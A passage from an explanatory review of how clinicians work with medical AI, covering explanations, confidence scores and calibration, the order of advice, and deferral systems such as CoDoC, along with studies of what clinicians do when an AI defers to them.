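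If explanations mainly make advice more persuasive, their overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. Spitzer and colleagues averaged results across all cases, and their model was right in most of them, so more persuasive advice raised the overall score. Jabbour and colleagues reported results for the biased model separately, which showed a failure that an average would have partly hidden.

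The reader's knowledge probably matters too. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the results for the medical students. It might also explain why the list did badly among radiologists if, as Spitzer and colleagues propose, seeing five named diagnoses discouraged them from thinking of a sixth.

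Even specialists can find a wrong answer convincing when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

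When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Relying on the sources was sensible, because the model was right about 93% of the time when most raters saw support and 66% when they did not. It failed in the rare cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible in other ways.

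Adding an explanation to an AI's answer can also fail to make clinicians more accurate. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 1,508 matched readings of possible melanomas. Compared with working alone, clinicians were 8.4 points more accurate with the AI's answer and 7.1 points more accurate with both the answer and an explanation. In both conditions, they were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

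### Confidence scores

A confidence score is well calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right. If an AI gives 100 diagnoses a score of 80% and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers often average these gaps across confidence levels, giving more weight to levels with more cases, and call the result the expected calibration error.

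Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful for catching errors. Suppose two AI systems each get 80 of 100 cases right. The first scores every case at 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a clinician find the 20 errors. The second scores 40 cases at 95% and gets 38 of them right, and scores the other 60 at 70% and gets 42 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 18 of its 20 errors are among the 60 cases with the lower score, so a clinician can tell which cases need a closer look.

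Some medical models produce confidence scores that track their accuracy. The image model in *MedJev* (2026) had an expected calibration error of 6.18% over 36,286 test examples, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. A developer could therefore also use the score to send uncertain cases to a clinician.

General-purpose models that rate their own confidence have done worse. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis at an average of 4.1 to 4.2 out of five. The ratings hardly changed from case to case, even when dermatologists were uncertain. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working without input from radiologists rated its confidence ten out of ten on every case it got wrong.

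It is unclear whether clinicians make better decisions when they see a useful confidence score. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 81% accurate. When the AI showed a confidence score below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it showed no score. These are reasonable responses to a warning, but they help patients only if clinicians change diagnoses that would otherwise be wrong. Scores of 90% or more did not significantly change trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract says they substantially increased trust.

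The abstract also reports that high scores led to overreliance and reduced accuracy. The reduction in accuracy was 1.5 points, which the paper reports as statistically significant (p = 0.020), while it reports an 8.7-point drop with low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). For both p-values to be correct, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second, yet the estimates for trust and agreement were about equally precise with high and low scores. Swapping the p-values would remove the discrepancy, so a misprint seems likely. In that case, the significant drop occurred with low scores, perhaps because the AI gave harder images lower scores. Participants also saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

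Two smaller studies also do not settle the question. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts looked at images of blood cells with the AI's prediction and a score for its uncertainty. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the score reduced that number. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of five and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This could mean that the display directed their attention well, or that they checked less.

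Clinicians' own confidence also affects whether they catch an error. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI made dentists and dental students more confident in both their right and wrong readings, so their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy. Dental radiologists' confidence continued to differ more clearly between right and wrong readings. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among radiologists who were equally accurate unaided, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from AI. Written explanations may help clinicians match their confidence to their accuracy. Among the primary care physicians in Xu's experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with a language model's explanation, and the benefit persisted when the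 AI was wrong.

### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's made little difference in Pesapane's experiment, even though it gives clinicians something to compare the AI's answer with. Wrong AI grades misled radiologists about as often in either order.

Clinicians who make their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it, though the advice can do more good than harm. The dermatology physicians who abandoned correct answers because of a citation had all written down their own answers first. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents read children's X-rays before seeing the AI's result. After seeing it, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%.

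Xu and colleagues also tested the order of presentation. Some participants diagnosed each image alone and then with the AI. The others saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or physicians, although Xu and colleagues write in the abstract that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong.

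The order did appear to affect how many participants counted as "deferential", meaning they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw written explanations, this share was 19 points higher when the AI came first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes the pattern as a form of automation bias. The measure is weak for physicians, however, because they saw wrong advice on an average of about 2.5 images. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of these would still count as deferential about three-quarters of the time.

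*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026; NCT06911645) is the most direct trial of the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other group wrote their own assessment first, pasted it into the system with the case, and could then revise it. The system also compared the two assessments and pointed out disagreements.

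| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources alone, who scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. When physicians went first, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's assessment.

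These scores combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so the trial cannot show which order helps physicians catch more errors. The AI scored nearly 90% on its own, so an order that made physicians rely on it more could raise their average score even if they also accepted more of its mistakes.

Asking physicians for an independent judgement first took an average of 57 seconds more per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in that group had not followed the instructions on every case; for example, some pasted in the case without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded these six, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. Over 20 cases, that would add about half an hour. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, and the physicians were typing structured answers,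 so the extra time in a clinic could be quite different.

Another small study found more agreement with the AI when its advice came second. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, gave physicians 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed the AI's. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's output from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% in the first group and 45–62% in the second. But the specialists were much more likely to be right and wrong on the same cases as the AI when they saw its answer second (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88) than when they had it from the start (0.29 to 0.60). Because the groups were small and made up of different physicians, this difference may reflect individual habits.

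The order of presentation can also change the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI repeated all of the physician's initial diagnoses far more often when it had read them first, even though it was instructed to disregard them. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published cases with 21 versions of eight language models. Adding a simulated clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include that diagnosis in their own list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

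One remedy for this influence is to have the system assess the case from the case information alone and show its assessment only after the clinician has answered. Lopez and colleagues tested another remedy, for when the model does see the clinician's view. They found that explicitly telling three models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy the models had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.

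## How should a system choose which cases to hand over?

A developer can use an AI's confidence score to determine which cases the AI answers and which it passes to a clinician, without showing the clinician the score. Under the simplest rule, the AI answers when its confidence is above a threshold, such as 90%, and defers otherwise.

The threshold sets the coverage. With a threshold of 90%, the second AI system in the earlier calibration example answers 40 of its 100 cases and passes on the other 60, including 18 of the 20 it would get wrong. With a threshold of 60%, it answers all 100 and gets those 20 wrong.

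This rule doesn't account for the clinician's accuracy. If an AI has a 70% chance of being right about a scan and radiologists get such scans right 60% of the time, deferring makes a correct answer less likely. The rule can also leave the AI with a case on which it is 92% accurate and a radiologist would be 99% accurate. Learning to defer addresses both problems by estimating the clinician's accuracy as well as the AI's and sending each case to whichever is more likely to be right.

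### When deferral raises accuracy

If the AI decides the cases it keeps and a clinician decides the rest, their combined accuracy is:

team accuracy = coverage × AI accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × clinician accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans. It keeps 800, on which it is 95% accurate, and defers 200, on which it would have been 70% accurate. On its own it would get 760 + 140 = 900 scans right, or 90%. The team's result depends on how clinicians do on the 200:

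| Clinicians' accuracy on the 200 deferred scans | Correct on the 800 kept scans | Correct on the 200 deferred scans | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 760 | 160 | 92% |
| 70% | 760 | 140 | 90% |
| 60% | 760 | 120 | 88% |

Deferral improves on the AI alone only if clinicians are more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases. If both are right on 70% of those cases, the hospital pays for 200 readings and gains no accuracy. If clinicians are right on only 60%, deferral lowers accuracy.

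Whether the team also beats clinicians working without AI depends on how accurately clinicians would read the other 800 scans. If they would get 93% of those right, they would score 90.4% on the full set, and the team's 92% would be better than either the AI or the clinicians could do alone. If they would get 97% right, they would score 93.6% on the full set, so the team would be somewhat less accurate, but clinicians would read 800 fewer scans. A hospital short of radiologists might accept that trade-off.

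A developer can easily make the mistake of putting clinicians' overall accuracy into the formula instead of their accuracy on the deferred scans. Accuracy on the deferred scans may be lower, because scans that are difficult for an AI are often difficult for people too. If clinicians score 90.4% overall but only 80% on the deferred scans, using the overall figure would predict a team accuracy of 94.1% instead of 92%.

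### How CoDoC decides

Google DeepMind and Google Research developed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an early deferral system for medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC is an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI. It works without access to the images or the AI's inner workings, which suits hospitals that are not allowed to modify the AI they buy.

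1. The developers collect past cases with three facts about each: the AI's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is), the clinician's opinion, and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. They divide the cases into four groups: disease that the clinician found, disease that the clinician missed, healthy people whom the clinician cleared, and healthy people whom the clinician flagged. For each group, they estimate how common each AI score is.
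3. They smooth these estimates, so that a handful of unusual cases cannot determine the result.
4. For every possible score, they calculate the advantage of deferring over accepting the AI's answer. A weight that they choose sets how much finding disease counts compared with avoiding false alarms.
5. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, this is typically a band of intermediate scores, while the AI's answer stands when the score is very low or very high.
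6. When a new patient's score falls inside the band, the case goes through the ordinary clinical workflow, without AI.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose 100 past scans had similar scores and the AI would call them all clear, but 10 of the women had cancer. Clinicians found 7 of the 10 cancers and wrongly recalled 5 of the 90 healthy women. Deferring scans with that score therefore finds 7 more cancers but causes 5 more false alarms, which most screening programmes would accept.

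The smoothing matters when there is little data. An earlier method searched past cases for the pair of cut-offs that would have given the best combined result. When the data contain few cancers, many pairs tie for the best result, and they may not do equally well on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods when they had plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

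### What CoDoC gained

The researchers tested CoDoC on past breast screening examinations from the UK and the US, and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom a reader clears. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Setting | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
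|---|---|---|---|
| UK breast screening, deferring to two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US breast imaging, deferring to one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third of five AI products | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, fifth of five AI products | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. An AI system that handed only some cases to these readers would have cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and Cemgil report that false positives would have fallen by 25%, but the specificities in their preprint imply a fall of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

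The preprint also describes a less labour-intensive version, which defers to a single reader, as more accurate than double reading with only 15% of one reader's workload. Its specificity was 96.5%, slightly higher than that of double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, which means it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. The study's tests counted sensitivity as no worse if it was up to five percentage points lower, and a screening programme might set a stricter limit.

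The US result shows why two readers combined can do better than either alone. The AI was much worse than the radiologists overall, but letting it decide roughly half of the examinations removed many of the radiologists' false alarms. The sensitivity figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 30 cancers.

In Dhaka, X-ray results determined who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC raised the specificity of three AI products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. With the two most accurate products, it gained some specificity but lost some sensitivity, and was not clearly better than the AI alone.

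To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped these two products, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, an advantage it would not have in practice, and allowed it up to ten separate deferral bands. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. Both products were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores could not be used to identify cases where the radiologists would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it buys any deferral system.

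### Should the clinician see the AI's answer?

CoDoC sends a case wholly to the AI or wholly to people. Clinicians could instead read cases with the AI's help, but an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues suggests that this is often a poor use of the AI. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which reports a talk by Rajpurkar, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays in a randomised study. The AI alone was better than 78% of them at ranking patients with a condition above those without it, and its probability estimates were closer to the truth than those of 90% of them. But giving radiologists the AI's output didn't improve their accuracy on average.

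The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When its confidence was low, the output made radiologists perform worse.

Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's answer only when they are unsure. Clinicians would have to read their cases without AI first, because they can't know whether they are unsure about a scan until they have looked at it. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar division, in which some cases go to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both.

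Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained a system to make this choice. For each decision, it could accept the AI's answer, defer to a radiologist, or defer to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, which they call deferral with guidance. They tested it on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI, so they had real data on how the AI's help affected radiologists. Each decision was whether one X-ray showed one of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

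The researchers repeated the test on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. Neither included AI-assisted readings, so they simulated both the AI's answers and those readings by changing correct answers to wrong ones at set rates.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | Best system without guidance | Best system with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
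| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral was no better than using the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect the dataset was too small for the system to learn when to choose a radiologist. With guidance as an option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, while radiologists handled 38.2% of the decisions. The AI's help had raised radiologists' average accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the gain must come from providing it where it helps and withholding it where it does harm.

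The system may not have been choosing between patients, though. One version received only the name of the finding, with no information about the X-ray or the AI's answer, and it also reached 97.5%. That version has to treat each finding the same way for every patient, always sending some to the AI and others to a radiologist with guidance. A hospital could do the same with a fixed list of findings. This would also save less work than the 38.2% suggests, because some findings would always need a radiologist, who would therefore have to open every X-ray.

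Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers into a single imaginary expert, because different combinations of radiologists had read different X-rays. Pooling tends to cancel out individual mistakes, and it hides the differences between strong and weak readers, which a hospital would want a deferral system to take into account.

A more elaborate training method, with mathematical proofs about how it should perform, did not help either. The version that used it reached at most 94.4% on Collab-CXR, and simpler versions did better.

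### Confident mistakes

All of these systems depend on some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, distinguish two ways confidence can fail. An overconfident model keeps cases it gets wrong, which puts patients at risk, while an underconfident one passes cases it could have handled to clinicians, which wastes their time.

Tang and Chen cite a series of studies from 2025 and 2026 which found that, for many general-purpose medical models, a model's stated certainty carries little information about whether it is right. Other work they cite found that a model's ability to abstain is almost unrelated to its accuracy, so a hospital cannot assume that a more accurate model will also be better at abstaining when it should. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant may be part of the cause, because it raises accuracy but inflates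 confidence.

In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose the AI still gets 900 right, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The 200 scans it defers are then effectively a random sample, so it is 90% accurate on the 800 it keeps, instead of 95%. Clinicians get 90.4% of the deferred scans right, their average for the whole set. The team's accuracy is 90.1%, compared with 92% when confidence was informative, and 80 errors go out without a clinician having seen the scan, twice as many as before.

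Developers can improve a model's confidence scores. Tang and Chen trained two versions of one medical image model on the same images. One wrote its answers as text, and the other gave a probability for each permitted answer. The two were about equally accurate, but in three of four types of task, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 9 to 126 times smaller for the second version. That version also had an extra component and received more detailed training signals, so the answer format alone may not explain the improvement.

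A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on the cases that matter most. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) built a language-model system that looks for disorders in medical reports and passes uncertain ones, with guidance, to people. They warn that standard calibration measures can mislead when a disorder is rare, and they propose an adjusted measure. If 95 of 100 reports are normal, a model can be well calibrated on those and badly overconfident on the other five, and still have a respectable average.

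### New patients and new hospitals

A deferral rule can also fail when the patients change. The rule reflects how accurate the AI and the clinicians were on the cases used to tune it, and the accuracy of either can differ at a hospital with different scanners or older patients.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested this by moving one of their breast-screening AI systems to a US screening centre whose patients were new to it, where it was less accurate. They then retuned CoDoC, but not the AI, on 8,783 local examinations. CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the centre's radiologists, at a similar specificity and with 55% fewer readings. They report that tuning on as few as 40 local cases still gave some improvement.

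This is good evidence for retuning at each new site, but it doesn't show that a hospital can safely use another site's rule unchanged. Retuning requires local cases with confirmed answers, which can take years to collect. In the UK data, researchers followed women for 39 months to find out who had cancer.

Some groups of patients may gain less than others even after tuning. In the UK, the AI had significantly lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred more of these women's scans and recovered much of the lost specificity. It still did no better than the reader alone.

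### Decisions that nobody made together

The CoDoC researchers used opinions that clinicians had recorded years earlier, without AI, and assumed that the same clinicians would have given the same opinions if CoDoC had deferred the cases to them. No radiologist in the study received a deferred case, which is why Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". Sun and colleagues also combined existing readings after the fact.

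Deferral in practice changes the clinician's work. Someone who used to read every scan now reads only those left after the AI has removed the easy ones, so difficult cases and disease are both more common. The clinician may also know that the AI declined to answer, and could read the case differently as a result. The CoDoC preprint lists this kind of interaction among its limitations and calls for prospective studies.

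A modest change in clinicians' behaviour could remove most of the benefit. In the example of 1,000 scans, the team reaches 92% accuracy if clinicians get 80% of the deferred scans right. If deferral lowered clinicians' accuracy on those scans to 72%, the team would score 90.4%, the same as if clinicians had read every scan. Deferral could also raise their accuracy, since clinicians with fewer scans to read might give each one more attention.

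### Are hard cases safer with a person?

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 is the clearest challenge so far to the common assumption that an AI should handle routine cases and leave the hard ones to doctors. The company announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

The MAI-DxO system works through a case in stages, as a doctor would. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask the patient and which tests to order, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It revises its working diagnosis after each result. Most earlier tests of medical AI gave the system a tidy summary of the case, which leaves out much of the difficulty of diagnosis.

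The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published, and on emergency cases of a more ordinary kind. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians using textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
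| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The AI's lead was larger on the very hard cases than on the typical ones. Based on these figures, a hospital that sent every very hard case to a generalist working alone would get 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 such cases than if the AI had kept them. A developer therefore cannot choose which cases to hand over by asking which ones doctors find difficult.

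But the results are not evidence against deferral in general, because a deferral system should hand over the cases that are hard for the AI. Most of these are among the 17% that MAI-DxO got wrong, and the published scores don't show how physicians did on them. If physicians solved a fair number and the AI's confidence was low on those cases, handing them over would still help. If physicians solved almost none, the AI should refer those cases to a specialist or order more tests.

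The comparison also leaves out much of what happens in a hospital. The physicians worked alone, although a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist, and the study included no specialist teams. The simulation provided findings to anyone who asked for them, but a real patient may forget a symptom, and a real doctor may notice something nobody thought to ask about. Journals also select unusual cases with known answers. A system that excels at them could still look for rare diseases in patients who have common ones or aren't ill at all, though its score on the emergency cases is somewhat reassuring. The study measured diagnoses and estimated test costs, but no patients were treated based on the results.

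Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to the Express Tribune, researchers will study how well it sorts people in emergency waiting rooms. Physicians will assess the patients independently, so the study will compare the AI with doctors but won't test handoffs between them.

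## What do clinicians do when told that the AI has deferred to them?

Estimates of team accuracy based on past records leave out any effect of a deferral on the clinician. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, measured that effect in the experiment mentioned at the start, which involved 259 hospital clinicians. When clinicians saw a notice that the AI was withholding an answer, they left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI.

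### How the experiment worked

A patient with acute respiratory failure can have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, or none of them. The standard treatment is antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each case therefore requires three separate decisions, and an AI can give an answer on some and defer on the others.

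The researchers built 45 cases from the records of real patients at one academic hospital. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine which conditions were present. An AI model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, making 135 predictions. Because the researchers knew the diagnoses, they could hide 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong (10% accurate) and leave 107 that were mostly right (91% accurate). They chose which predictions to hide themselves, rather than using software, so the study could examine how clinicians respond to a deferral separately from whether the system deferred on the right decisions.

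Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey:

1. The first three cases came without AI.
2. The clinician then read an introduction to the AI. The researchers had randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to a version that hid the 28 unreliable ones.
3. The last six cases came with AI, in random order. Three of them included at least one of the 28 predictions, and the other three included none.

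When the AI deferred on a condition, the notice "the model defers to you" replaced the score for that condition, while the scores for the other conditions stayed on the screen. Clinicians saw this notice three or four times on average. Before starting, everyone in the deferral group had to pass a comprehension check on what a deferral means. The options were that the tool predicts the condition is absent, that it predicts the condition is present, or that it may predict either and is leaving the assessment to the clinician. Participants had to choose the last option to continue.

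The clinicians in this experiment made every decision themselves, including those for which the AI gave an answer. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to missing information when they are already responsible for the whole case.

### Fewer unnecessary treatments, but more missed ones

The revised version of the paper gives these results for treatment decisions on the 28 affected predictions:

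| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that was absent (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a present condition untreated (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed almost all of the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but none of the missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left about 31 untreated without AI and about 42 when the AI deferred, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%, but that drop was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a drop of ten points, so they could easily have missed a real drop of seven. Researchers who reported only accuracy could have wrongly concluded that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would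 without AI.

Deferral affected diagnosis less than treatment. Clinicians' diagnoses were right 63% of the time without AI, 53% when the AI gave a wrong prediction and 62% when it deferred. Clinicians missed 39% of the conditions without AI and 46% when it deferred, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as their main outcome. By that measure, the experiment favoured deferring over showing a wrong prediction. The result on missed treatments deserves more caution because it was not the main outcome. The August 2025 version of the paper led with accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%, which are also for diagnosis, not treatment.

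The AI deferred on about one decision in five, and the condition was present in about half of those. At that rate, 11 more misses per 100 comes to roughly one extra untreated condition in every 100 treatment decisions overall, or in every 33 patients. The predictions that the AI did show may have prevented about as many. In the August 2025 version, clinicians in the deferral group missed 22% of needed treatments where the AI gave an answer, compared with 29% without AI, though that difference could also be due to chance.

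This evidence fairly clearly favors deferral over showing every prediction. Clinicians who saw the deferral notice missed about as many treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions, and they gave fewer unnecessary ones. These findings are a bigger problem for a hospital that estimated the combined accuracy of its clinicians and AI by assuming that clinicians would handle a deferred condition as they would without the AI.

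### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that clinicians take a deferral to mean that the condition is absent. The miss rates fit this well. When a condition was present and the AI's prediction was wrong, the AI had given it a low score. Clinicians who saw that score missed 41% of treatments, and those who saw only the deferral notice missed 42%. The diagnosis rates also fit. In the August 2025 version, unnecessary diagnoses fell from 27% to 21% under deferral while missed ones rose, as one would expect if clinicians had become less willing to diagnose a deferred condition whether or not the patient had it. Everyone had passed the comprehension check, but clinicians may have picked the right definition from a list and still read the notice differently when looking at a patient's chart.

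If clinicians did read deferrals this way, they were mistaken, because about half of the deferred conditions were present, compared with roughly a third of all the conditions in the study. These figures are inferred from how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. Real deferral systems may also defer more often when a condition is present. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that a model trained to defer handed over a disproportionate share of cases from the rarer class at every level of coverage, and in medicine the rarer class is usually the patients with the disease.

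Alternatively, the scores on the screen may draw clinicians' attention away from the condition that has no score. Suppose the AI gives COPD a score of 85, gives heart failure 15 and defers on pneumonia. COPD would explain the patient's breathlessness, so a clinician might prescribe steroids without considering whether the patient also has an infection. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. This bias would produce the same errors as reading the notice as "absent", so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

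The third explanation is that a deferral makes a case seem harder. Clinicians rated difficulty from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with deferral. According to Jabbour and colleagues, this could have pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research has linked to diagnostic errors. This explanation seems the least likely of the three, because the increase was small and clinicians who were reasoning worse in general should have given more unnecessary treatments too.

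None of these accounts explains why misses rose more for treatment (11 points) than for diagnosis (7 points). The question format may have contributed, because clinicians had to rate the likelihood of every condition but could leave one untreated by selecting nothing. Treatment decisions may also be easier to sway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the breast-imaging simulation described earlier, found that residents who saw a wrong risk estimate got only the management wrong more often than they got only the classification wrong, which happened in 4.3% of evaluations. However, those residents were responding to bad advice rather than to a deferral.

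The 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than physicians, seemed to depend more on the AI. In the August 2025 version, wrong predictions cut their diagnostic accuracy from 72% to 51%, compared with a fall from 65% to 59% among physicians. When the AI deferred, they scored 66% and physicians scored 63%, and both groups missed more diagnoses than they had without AI. These figures are exploratory, and the groups were too small for the researchers to test the differences. The physicians' lower score without AI is a sign of how noisy the numbers are. Comparisons involving clinicians who had never used AI deserve the same caution. These clinicians made up about 70% of the sample, so the main result comes mostly from people new to such tools.

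### An experiment in which the notice helped

Outside medicine, a deferral notice has made people more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Many of these photographs contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. Their system handed a photograph to a person when the AI's score fell in a range where people had been more reliable than the AI. At the setting they chose, it handed over about 1% of photographs.

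They then asked 198 online participants whether there was an animal in each of 80 deferred photographs. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's answer and 20 with both. The researchers had selected the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly half of them.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 58.4% |
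| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| AI's answer | about 56% |
| Deferral notice and AI's answer | about 59% |

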